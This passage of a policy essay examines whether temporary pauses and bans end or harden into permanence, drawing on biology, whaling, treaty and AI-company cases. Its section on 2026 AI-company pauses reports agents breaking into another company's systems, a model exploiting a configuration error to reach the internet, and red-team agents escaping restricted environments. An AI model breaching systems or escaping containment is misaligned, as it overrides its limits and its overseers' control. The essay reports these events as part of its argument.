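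A better test is how an extension affects the next decision. Suppose an assembly extends a ban on interstellar launches by 20 years. If the ban's opponents still have the same votes, money and access to evidence when the 20 years are up, the extension has only delayed them. But by then the officials who run the ban may have taken control of the schools, or the would-be settlers may have lost their shipyards and engineers. Equally good arguments would then be less likely to win. MacAskill's rulers fail this test at the first step, because they spend their 10 years making themselves harder to remove.

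A pause is also easier to end if people say what they are waiting to find out. A society that extends the pause until it knows whether digital minds can suffer could in principle get its answer and end the pause, whereas a society waiting until people are wiser can always extend it again. Even a definite question doesn't guarantee that the pause will end, because people can answer it and keep the ban anyway, as happened with whaling.

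### The arithmetic of renewal

How long a renewable pause lasts depends on whether the chance of ending it changes from one renewal to the next, and on whether its terms get longer. The table compares five invented cases, each with a first term of 10 years and a 10 percent chance of ending at the first renewal.

| Length of terms | Chance of ending at each renewal | Still running after 200 years | Never ends | Average length |
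|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years each | 10 percent every time | 12 percent | 0 | 100 years |
| 10 years each | Halves each time | 81 percent | 81 percent | Infinite |
| Double each time | 10 percent every time | 66 percent | 0 | Infinite |
| 10 years each | Doubles each time | 0 | 0 | 31 years |
| Halve each time | 10 percent every time | 0 | 0 | 18 years |

If a pause has a constant 10 percent chance of ending at each renewal, it is certain to end eventually and lasts 10 terms on average. If the chance starts at 10 percent and halves at every renewal, the pause has about an 81 percent chance of never ending. Nearly all the pauses that do end in this second case end within the first few renewals.

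If each term is twice as long as the last, the pause is certain to end, but its average length is infinite. The chance of reaching each new term is only a tenth lower than the chance of reaching the one before, so later terms add more and more to the average. The average is infinite whenever the chance of ending after each term is 50 percent or less. At 50 percent, half of all such pauses would end after 10 years and three quarters within 30, but a few would last so long that the average would still be infinite. At 60 percent, the average would be only 50 years.

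MacAskill's rulers follow the doubling pattern, in which ten stages of 10, 20, 40 years and so on add up to 10,230 years. If each stage had a 90 percent chance of success, they would have about a 35 percent chance of completing all ten. To last as long with ordinary 10-year terms, they would need 1,023 successes in a row, which is practically impossible at the same odds. But to have a real chance of ruling forever, they would also have to become more secure at every stage, as in the second row.

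The chance that a pause will end can fall for good or bad reasons. The arithmetic would be the same whether people had learned that the danger was greater than they thought or the pause's opponents had lost their votes.

Competition can make a pause more likely to end the longer it lasts. A country that pauses alone uses up its lead over its rivals, so if it starts six months ahead and extends its pause a month at a time, it will be under great pressure to resume by the sixth month. If all its rivals joined the pause, that pressure would disappear. A unilateral pause is therefore likely to be short, but the universal pause that a long reflection requires would lack one of the main forces that end pauses.

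### Two pauses in biology that ended

In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other biologists published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and experiments that would add genes from tumour viruses to bacteria. The pause was to last until the hazards had been better evaluated or scientists had found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The letter set no end date, but it proposed an international meeting early the next year.

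About 140 people, most of them biologists, held that meeting at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could restart with precautions matched to the risk, and that scientists should keep putting off a few of the most dangerous experiments. The voluntary pause had lasted seven months. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American biology, issued formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them.

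The scientists who had asked for this pause were also holding up their own experiments, so they had a strong reason to finish the safety discussion quickly. Critics could say they had a reason to rush it.

The US government's pause on gain-of-function research lasted just over three years. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It said the pause would last until the government had consulted widely and adopted a new policy, and it allowed exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security. The National Institutes of Health lifted the pause in December 2017, after the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such experiments.

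This pause would have continued if officials had done nothing, yet it ended after three years and two months. A pause that continues by default therefore does not always become permanent. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, pending another policy.

### Whaling

The International Whaling Commission, whose member governments set limits on whaling, voted in 1982 to reduce commercial catches to zero from the 1985–86 season. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions. The members promised to assess the effects on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest" and to consider setting other limits, but they gave the ban no expiry date. The limit stays at zero unless three quarters of those voting agree to change it.

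The Commission's scientists developed a method for setting safe catch limits. When members were slow to adopt it, the chairman of the scientific committee resigned in protest in 1993. The Commission accepted the method in 1994 but didn't use it, because members first had to agree on how to inspect the hunt, and they never did. The ban continued even though the scientists had answered much of the original question.

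In 2006 a declaration that the moratorium on commercial whaling was no longer necessary passed by 33 votes to 32, but the ban stayed in place because ending it required a three-quarters majority. In 2018 Japan proposed a package that would have allowed some commercial whaling again, and it was defeated by 41 votes to 27. If keeping the ban had required three quarters of the vote instead, those 41 votes, about 60 percent, would not have been enough.

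This history supports only half of Hanson's prediction. A minority could keep a temporary ban in force, but members' support for it does not seem to have grown steadily. Opponents of the ban cast 22 percent of the votes in 1982 and 40 percent in 2018. The comparison is rough because the proposals differed and both sides had encouraged friendly governments to join the Commission. Some supporters, such as Australia, already opposed commercial whaling on principle before 1982, so the ban did not create their opposition.

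Countries that wanted to hunt whales found ways around the ban. Norway had lodged a formal objection, so the ban didn't bind it, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the International Whaling Commission, rejoined with a reservation to the ban, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Japan left in 2019. These exemptions and departures probably made the ban easier to keep, because the governments that most opposed it could allow whaling without winning a vote to end it.

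### Antarctic mining

The ban on Antarctic mining grew out of a temporary pause that was meant to lead to mining. In 1977 the consultative parties, the countries that make decisions under the Antarctic Treaty, urged everyone to refrain from mineral exploration while they negotiated rules for it. They agreed on rules in 1988, but Australia and France withdrew their support the following year. In 1991 the parties adopted a protocol that bans all mineral activity except scientific research.

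This mining ban has no expiry date, though many people believe it expires in 2048. Until then, any change needs the unanimous agreement of the consultative parties. From January 2048, 50 years after the protocol took effect, any one of them can call a conference to review it. A change would then need a majority of all the parties, including three quarters of the 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991, and all 26 would have to ratify it. The ban would also have to stay until binding rules on mining were in force.

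Any country can still leave the protocol if a change adopted by a conference hasn't taken effect within three years. Its withdrawal takes effect two years after it gives notice. A single country that refused to ratify could therefore block a change for everyone who stayed, but it couldn't keep the others in the protocol forever.

The parties seem to have chosen the ban deliberately rather than drifted into it. They had a finished alternative and rejected it, partly because views about the environment had changed since 1977. A supporter of the long reflection could call this a success, since the temporary restraint gave people time to change their minds before anyone had started to dig.

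### The nuclear treaty and the United Nations

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five that had tested them by 1967 may keep theirs but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Some of the governments that drafted the treaty didn't want to commit forever, so the drafters gave it a term of 25 years. A conference would then decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The treaty did not list letting it lapse as an option.

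In 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, without a vote, after noting that a majority was in favour. Indonesia and several other countries had preferred renewable 25-year periods. These would have given countries without nuclear weapons a regular chance to ask what the nuclear powers had done about disarmament before deciding whether to renew the treaty. The parties now review the treaty every five years instead, but it continues whatever the outcome. The reviews of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

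No country blocked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from ending when it came up for extension in 1995, and a simple majority could have chosen a shorter extension. Most countries probably thought a permanent treaty made them safer. But making it permanent meant there would be no later decision on whether to extend it, and it left the five nuclear powers in the position they had held in 1970.

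The founders of the United Nations made a weaker promise. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, many smaller countries disliked the veto that the five permanent members of the Security Council would have. They accepted it partly because the Charter would let countries reconsider it later. If members hadn't held a review conference within ten years, the General Assembly would have to put a proposal for one on its agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council could then call the conference, and no country could veto that decision.

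The UN General Assembly took up the question of a conference to review the Charter on schedule in 1955. It decided to hold one "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to consider when. The committee kept reporting into the 1960s, but the conference has never taken place. A conference was easy to call, but all five permanent members of the Security Council would have had to ratify any change it proposed, so the countries that wanted to limit the veto had little to gain from one. Members have amended the Charter without one, for example to enlarge the Security Council.

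### An interim agreement that people replaced

Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites, kept its promise to renegotiate. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries set it up under interim agreements in 1964. The United States had 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent, however many countries joined. An American company, COMSAT, ran the system.

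The United States accepted a duty to renegotiate in exchange for quick agreement on such favourable terms. The interim agreements required Intelsat's governing committee to report on the alternatives and the US government to call a conference. The committee reported in December 1968, and talks began in February 1969. They nearly stalled over the number of competing proposals, until Japan and Australia put forward a compromise. The definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share at 40 percent, however much the country used the system, and took management away from COMSAT after a transition that ran until 1979.

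The United States, the strongest member, gave up its majority, as it had expected to when it signed. Forethought thinks other countries joined partly because the first agreements were temporary. The United States also needed those countries, because their governments had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and it wanted the project to win goodwill during the Cold War.

The member that gained most from the existing arrangement had to call the talks, and someone had to publish the alternatives before the talks began. The founders of a long reflection could copy this. Their constitution could require the institutions that run the pause to publish a detailed plan for ending it before each renewal, and to call the assembly that would vote on it. Those institutions might still write a bad plan on purpose, so their opponents should be able to publish their own.

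Intelsat's interim agreements lasted for more than eight years, and the definitive agreements that replaced them were meant to be permanent. Members kept those until 2001, when they privatized Intelsat under pressure from competitors. The case shows that countries can deliberately replace an interim arrangement, but replacing it is different from ending it. Forethought recommends explicitly interim rules for any international project to build AGI, but the people drafting them would still have to consider that permanent rules might follow.

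### Recent pauses at AI companies

Two AI companies paused some of their work in 2026, which gives a small test of MacAskill's idea that short pauses lead to longer ones. In July, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied smaller ones. It also reviewed its suspended research projects one at a time and let each resume only when it met new security rules.

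OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reported that the company set no date for resuming and would wait until it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause lasted 11 days by OpenAI's count, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training restarted on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI told teams of its agents to try to escape from their restricted environments. Some reached the internet, and the company fixed the flaws they had used.

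OpenAI decided for itself when it was confident enough to resume training. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that test AI systems, had separately found weaknesses in its internal safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The pause ended in less than two weeks at a company that loses money and ground to its rivals every day, but a condition such as "when we are confident" might never end a pause in a society that is content to wait.

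These pauses recurred but did not get longer. OpenAI stopped, restarted and stopped again for a new reason, and Teknisk Ukeblad reported that the company expected to need more pauses. This is some evidence against a natural tendency for short pauses to lengthen, at least under competition. It has little bearing on MacAskill's own example, in which a government with a comfortable lead orders the pause.

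Anthropic, a rival company, came closer to his proposal. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei also wrote that he considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, so he presumably doesn't see the delay as the start of a much longer pause.

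Amodei gave a reason to expect few extensions of a pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would lose it after two six-week delays.

Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days and that the company may lengthen the wait. Lengthening it would be a small example of bootstrapping.

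### What the cases have in common

The table sets the cases side by side.

| Arrangement | Promised end or review | If nobody acted | Who could end or change it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better safety knowledge, with a meeting in early 1975 | Continued as a voluntary norm | The scientists who observed it | Mostly ended after 7 months |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | A new policy | Continued | The US government | Ended after 3 years and 2 months |
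| Whaling, 1982 | Review by 1990 | Continues | Three quarters of votes cast | Still in force |
| Antarctic mining, 1991 | Optional review from 2048 | Continues | All consultative parties until 2048, then the rules above | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Decision after 25 years | The treaty did not say | A majority of parties, in 1995 | Made indefinite |
| UN Charter, 1945 | Vote on a review conference after 10 years | Continues | Two thirds of members, including all five permanent members | No review conference |
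| Intelsat, 1964 | Compulsory renegotiation | Interim rules continued | Member governments | Replaced in 1973 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Confidence in new safeguards | Continued | OpenAI | Ended after 11 days |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | January, or later if safety work falls short | Company must judge its progress | Anthropic | Undecided when announced |

Most of these arrangements, including those that ended, would have continued if nobody had acted. This default seems to matter most when the threshold for changing it is high. A few officials could end the funding pause, but a bare majority against the whaling ban was not enough to lift it.

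The pauses that ended also hurt people who could push to end them. Biologists lost experiments, and OpenAI lost time to its competitors. The bans that lasted put less pressure on the people they bound, since most members of the whaling commission don't hunt whales and the Antarctic ban hasn't yet forced anyone to close a mine. A ban on interstellar probes would probably resemble the Antarctic ban in this respect, while a ban on treatments for ageing would be more like the research pauses.

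The pauses that ended each had a definite task to complete before work could resume, such as writing guidelines or repairing software, and somebody responsible for completing it. Moral inquiry has no such task unless people invent one. They could, for instance, promise to draft rules for dividing the galaxies and end the pause when the rules were ready, but finishing the rules would not mean they had answered the moral questions.

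These comparisons rest on a handful of cases chosen because they illustrate the problem. People remember temporary measures that became permanent and forget the many that ended on time, so the cases can't show how often either happens. The short pauses were also mostly voluntary or national, while the lasting arrangements were treaties, and that difference might explain the outcomes better than the voting rules or the distribution of losses.

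Some of these lasting bans may be worth keeping. Many people would say that whales and Antarctica are better off for them, and that more countries would have nuclear weapons without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A ban causes permanent stagnation only if it outlasts the reasons for it, and even for whaling, reasonable people disagree about whether that has happened.

None of these cases resembles a pause of centuries. The oldest, the UN Charter, is about 80 years old, less than 1 percent of the 10,000 years MacAskill once had in mind. The treaties also let countries leave in ways that a long reflection couldn't. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and then tested a nuclear bomb, and the treaty survived. A ban on interstellar settlement might not survive a single such exit, so its enforcers would have to remove the option to leave that has made these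 other bans easier to tolerate.

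## Reflection without a general halt

If people can't rely on a pause to end, a much smaller pause, or none at all, might be better. MacAskill's broader goal of viatopia may not require a general halt. Other proposals would ban only a few choices, let humanity expand while it reflects, or have AI do most of the reflecting within a few years. The critics charged that a long reflection has no stopping rule, favours those already in power and turns into a custom. Each alternative also has to deal with the danger that somebody makes an irreversible choice while everyone else is still thinking.

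### Viatopia

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) presents the long reflection as only one version of viatopia. He compares viatopia to a good education, which helps a teenager who doesn't yet know what career to choose. A viatopian society would be rich, scientifically advanced and very unlikely to suffer a catastrophe, and it could avoid war and gain from trade. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, help better arguments win, and make decisions in ways that give people as much as possible of what they value. It would be stable enough that these structures "cannot be easily overturned".

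None of these conditions requires a halt to growth, and MacAskill now thinks it unwise to assume that viatopia has to last a long time. But his exact definition allows a high risk of permanent stagnation. A society qualifies if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Suppose a society has a 40 percent chance of stagnating forever, an outcome with zero value, and a 60 percent chance of the best feasible outcome. Its expected value is 60 percent of the best feasible outcome's, so it is a viatopia. MacAskill's alternative definition, for people who don't think value comes in numerical amounts, would exclude this society because it requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome.

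The stability condition could bring the old problem back, since structures that are hard to overturn might outlive their purpose. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that founders can lock in "a method that doesn't involve lock-in itself". His example is the United States Constitution, which left far more room for debate and change than a constitution giving one family absolute power would have. But much depends on what the founders protect. The Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress end the import of slaves, and Congress ended the trade on the first day it could. The Constitution also guarantees every state an equal vote in the Senate unless the state agrees to give it up, and this guarantee has no expiry date.

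The condition about keeping many futures possible seems more troublesome. Choosing one future means giving up others, so a viatopia would eventually have to break this condition to reach any of them, and MacAskill doesn't say when. One reader of the newsletter version of the essay, published by Forethought, wants society to stay provisional even eons from now, because people might mistake a narrow end state for a grand vision. Such a society could keep growing and changing, so it wouldn't be a plateau in Bostrom's sense. But if good futures are as narrow a target as MacAskill believes, it would probably miss most of what it could achieve.

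One could also treat reflection as part of ordinary politics. People already argue about how to live together and revise their laws when they change their minds, and a good future might consist of doing this better, within limits that rule out atrocities. Reflection would then need no stopping rule, because nothing would be put on hold until it finished. However, somebody would have to set the limits, and any irreversible step would still need a separate decision.

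MacAskill is firmer that power should be widely distributed. He told 80,000 Hours that any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral view and would be less likely than most people to reflect on it well. He thinks the most promising route to a near-best future is for groups with different values to trade, which doesn't require everyone to agree. But two groups of utilitarians that disagree about what happiness is may have little to trade. They would gain from a joint project only if some hybrid life were, by each view's standards, more than half as good as the ideal life, and MacAskill guesses that there is generally no such life.

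Commenters on the essay doubted that viatopia is easier to describe than utopia. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing one should be better at describing the other. The comparison with education is a reasonable answer for wealth and safety, which help with almost any goal, but it works less well for the condition that better arguments should win. Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and thinks a solution would need a breakthrough in how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept.

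Another commenter, Simon, suggested that markets could serve as a viatopia if governments prevented monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. Ord replied that economists' theorems about ideal markets guarantee only an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A world that is wonderful for one person and miserable for 8 billion can meet that standard. Simon agreed that redistribution would have to be part of the plan.

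Charbel Raphael would ask every organization that builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every field) to sign a few principles, such as distributing power and avoiding irreversible lock-in. Raphael cites the United Nations Charter as a case where countries agreed on principles without becoming alike. But signatures wouldn't stop a group that wanted the galaxy for itself. To keep many futures possible, a viatopia would still need some kind of ban to prevent that group from launching.

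### Banning only a few choices

Hanson concedes that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. The obvious candidate is a ban on settling or claiming anything beyond the solar system, which would still let growth and science continue inside it.

People would have plenty of room for growth at first. The Sun gives out about 19 trillion times as much energy as the world now uses. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would take about 1,500 years to use all of that output. If robots doubled energy use every year, it would take 44. A ban that looked trivial in an ordinary economy could therefore become a serious constraint within a lifetime in one growing very fast. People would then have a reason to end the ban, but also to break it.

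Governments have already agreed to something similar. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, and it hasn't stopped them from exploring. It's debatable how much the treaty forbids, since a 2015 United States law lets Americans own what they mine from asteroids. No country has yet had much to gain from breaking the treaty, so we can learn little from it about whether a similar ban would hold if a country could gain a galaxy by breaking it.

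Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes a ban on sending out self-replicating probes that would last until people had agreed on a short code of rules and built an AI, the nightwatchman, to enforce it. Every probe would then carry a copy of the AI, which would stay more powerful than the settlers and prevent them from sending out probes without a copy. The code would forbid settlers to seize other people's territory, endanger the whole universe or create suffering on an astronomical scale. They would otherwise govern themselves.

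This ban has a better stopping rule than most, because people can tell more easily whether they have built a machine than whether they have become wise. But Forethought would also delay the launches until people had reflected sufficiently on the code, and perhaps until they were close to technological maturity, so the stopping rule is still partly vague.

The code could also become permanent even if the ban didn't. Forethought accepts that sending out the nightwatchmen would be a lock-in event. A legitimate authority, such as a vote of all the settlements, could update their rules, but as the universe expands, updates would stop reaching the most distant settlements. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. This expiry date would be unusually dependable, but it is perhaps billions of years away and would end the protection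 against suffering.

Forethought wants the expected number of failures across all settlements and all time to be far below one. If people settled 20 billion galaxies with a million star systems in each, keeping the total to 0.01 expected failures would require each system's nightwatchman to have a lifetime failure risk of about one in 2 quintillion. Identical nightwatchmen might all share the same fault, but varying the designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Forethought would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the machines would enforce only the narrow code.

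A ban that starts at the edge of the solar system also does nothing to limit competition inside it, so one group might already control the solar system by the time people vote on ending the ban. In October 2026 Forethought published estimates of what could happen if one country got far ahead in space. Interceptors that shot down rivals' rockets as they left Earth would cost roughly $150–390 billion to set up. Forethought gives about an 85 percent chance that growth in space produces a large lead that rivals could still recover from, and about a 5 percent chance that it lets the leader dominate everyone. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* is more worried, and thinks the first group to start surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would have a high chance of gaining a decisive advantage.

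MacAskill raised a related problem with pauses in AI training when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. If companies stopped training new systems but kept collecting chips, whoever broke the pause could then advance much faster than before. A ban on interstellar launches has the same weakness if growth continues. Growth makes such a narrow ban easier to live under, but it also makes a violation harder to contain. After 1,000 years, a group that broke the ban might be able to send out a million probes in a day, compared with one at the start.

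### Reflection alongside expansion

Larks thinks humanity should reflect while it grows and spreads to other galaxies, partly because practical work keeps people's thinking grounded. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* reaches the same conclusion, arguing that any step in a chain of reasoning may contain an error, so people who reason for a long time without testing their conclusions will probably go wrong. If each step were 99 percent reliable, a chain of 100 steps would be free of errors only 37 percent of the time.

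With no pause, people wouldn't need a stopping rule, and they couldn't grow attached to waiting. But practical experience helps only if people can act on what they learn, and distance slows communication. Sending a message and getting a reply takes about eight hours for Neptune, eight and a half years for the nearest star, about 150,000 years for the far side of the Milky Way and about 5 million years for the Andromeda galaxy. Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites, notes that past empires held together with delays of up to about three months. A one-way message to the nearest star takes about 17 times as long.

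Settlers could still hear a good argument from Earth and change their own laws, but people on Earth would lose the power to correct those who didn't want to listen. In the nineteenth century, Britain used its navy as well as its arguments against the slave trade. If settlers in Andromeda kept slaves, nobody on Earth would learn of it for 2.5 million years, and a fleet would take at least as long again to get there, so the slaveholders might have 5 million years to prepare.

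Expansion spreads the risk of moral error. If each settlement had an independent 5 percent chance of finding the right values, about one in twenty would almost certainly succeed, whereas a single joint reflection might have a 5 percent chance of succeeding everywhere and a 95 percent chance of failing everywhere. Total utilitarians should be indifferent between the two, but many other people would prefer the near-certainty of some success. But the same arithmetic applies to atrocities. If each of a billion settlements had a one in a million chance of becoming monstrous, about a thousand would.

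The settlements' values would depend on speed as well as reflection. The volume a group can reach grows with the cube of its speed, so a group that expands 50% faster than another will cover about 3.4 times as much space in the same time. Groups that stop to think will end up with less. Forethought warns that settlers might also burn much of what they find just to get ahead, which would favour groups that value only acquiring more. Having no pause would also favour the powerful, because whoever had the best rockets at the start would have a large advantage.

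Going without any pause therefore also risks a permanent loss, and people have to compare that risk with the risk that a pause never ends. Suppose that going ahead now is worth 1, and that a general pause would double this if it ended but has a 30 percent chance of never ending. If an endless pause is worth nothing, the general pause is worth 1.4 on average. A narrow ban that brought half the gain, with a 5 percent chance of never ending, would be worth 1.425. On these invented numbers, either kind of pause is better than none, and the narrow ban is slightly better than the general pause. But if the ban brought only a quarter of the gain, it would be worth about 1.19, and the general pause would be the better choice.

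### Reflection in days or years

*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* describes a planet-sized computer that could in principle perform 10⁴² operations a second, a million times as many as all human thinking so far has required. If 100 billion people have lived for 50 years each, MacAskill's 10 billion debaters would live 20 times as many years in total during their 10,000-year reflection. The computer could match all their thinking in 20 millionths of a second. If the reflection needed only computation, computer speed wouldn't hold it up.

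Finishing quickly would make a pause less likely to fail in either way. In the earlier example of weak enforcement, the chance that somebody would break the ban within 1,000 years was 89 percent. At the same rate, the chance over five years is about 1 percent. A five-year pause would also give strong enforcers much less time to escape control. But the danger could be greatest in the years when people first build such machines, because they may compete hardest then.

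This was one of Stocker's objections. Tristan Katz, a reader of MacAskill's essay, argued that the priority should be to delay superintelligence until people can make it safe, which would mean a pause before the reflection began. Stocker's other objection was that a reflection of a few days would be too short for Ord's account of history. That is more a problem for Ord's account than for humanity, and Stocker says Ord would probably be very pleased.

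Stocker also doubts that philosophy is mostly computation. He thinks Thucydides couldn't have written his history, which was meant to last for all time, without living in a particular place under particular pressures. The method might also raise a moral problem if it meant creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI minds. Philosophers who owed their conclusions to that process might be slow to condemn it.

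*For A Deep Reflection* replies to general doubts about reflection with an argument much like Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. Anyone who thinks that more reflection wouldn't improve big decisions should probably want less of it than we have now, because the present amount is unlikely to be exactly right, yet few people want less. It also predicts that AI will improve the quality of reflection as well as its speed, and points to how much AI systems have improved since 2023.

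*Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel 2025) defines deep reflection as a comprehensive study of the considerations that bear on how to achieve the best future. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Arel added that society must also be likely to act on the results. MacAskill thinks people are most likely to fail at this step. He told 80,000 Hours that people often accept every argument for vegetarianism, or for giving to charity, and then do nothing. Some might refuse to listen at all. A religious believer might think it wrong to risk losing the faith, and future technology could let people shut out opposing views or even alter their own minds so that they never considered them. MacAskill has also allowed that others might listen to AI advisers but insist on doing the thinking themselves. The reflection would then be slow again.

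They might have a good reason to insist. In *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought, 2026), Stefan Torges argues that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming". A simulation might show what someone would believe after long reflection, but that person would still have to decide whether to accept the simulated self as an authority. In a footnote to the essay in Forethought's newsletter, he considers an AI that predicts what a person will become. If the person would grow cynical when told they will be cynical, and generous when told they will be generous, either prediction would come true, so the AI makes the choice for the person by picking which one to reveal.

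This argument is convincing for questions about what kind of people to become. It is weaker for factual questions, such as whether a certain kind of digital mind can suffer, because people could use the answer without having been changed by the search for it. AI might therefore finish the factual part of a long reflection in a few years, while the rest might take generations.

If people did defer to AI, its designers would gain a great deal of influence. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, and that a handful of companies now decide what its character will be. AI advisers might also flatter their users and confirm their existing views, and billions of people could then reflect for years without learning much. In an earlier essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggested making superintelligent advisers widely available to help citizens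 keep power democratically distributed. That would help only if the advisers differed enough to notice one another's mistakes.

A quick reflection still needs a rule for ending, because people could always find a reason to wait another month. But a few years of unnecessary delay would do little harm, and people who remembered life before the pause would still be around to object.

### How the alternatives compare

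The table shows how each alternative does against the three charges and against the danger that somebody else acts first.

| Alternative | No stopping rule | Favours those in power | Becomes a custom | Somebody else acts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viatopia | Growth needn't wait, but nobody has said when to give up options | Depends on who designs its structures | Could happen if keeping options open becomes the goal | Not answered without some kind of ban |
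| Narrow ban | Mostly answered if the ban ends when people finish a definite task | Not answered, because one country could come to dominate the solar system | Could happen, since a light ban causes few complaints | Answered only if inspectors can stop every launch |
| Reflection alongside expansion | Answered, because there is no pause to end | Favours whoever can expand fastest | Answered | Not answered |
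| Reflection by AI | Not answered, but delay matters less | Not answered, because a few companies shape the advisers | Mostly answered if it takes only a few years | Less time for a violation, but people may race to build the AI |

People could combine some of these by banning only launches beyond the solar system, letting growth continue inside it, and using AI to work out a code for settlers within a few years. The ban would then last only until the code was finished, and most people would hardly notice it. But if people refused to accept a code written by AI, they would have to extend the ban while they wrote one themselves.
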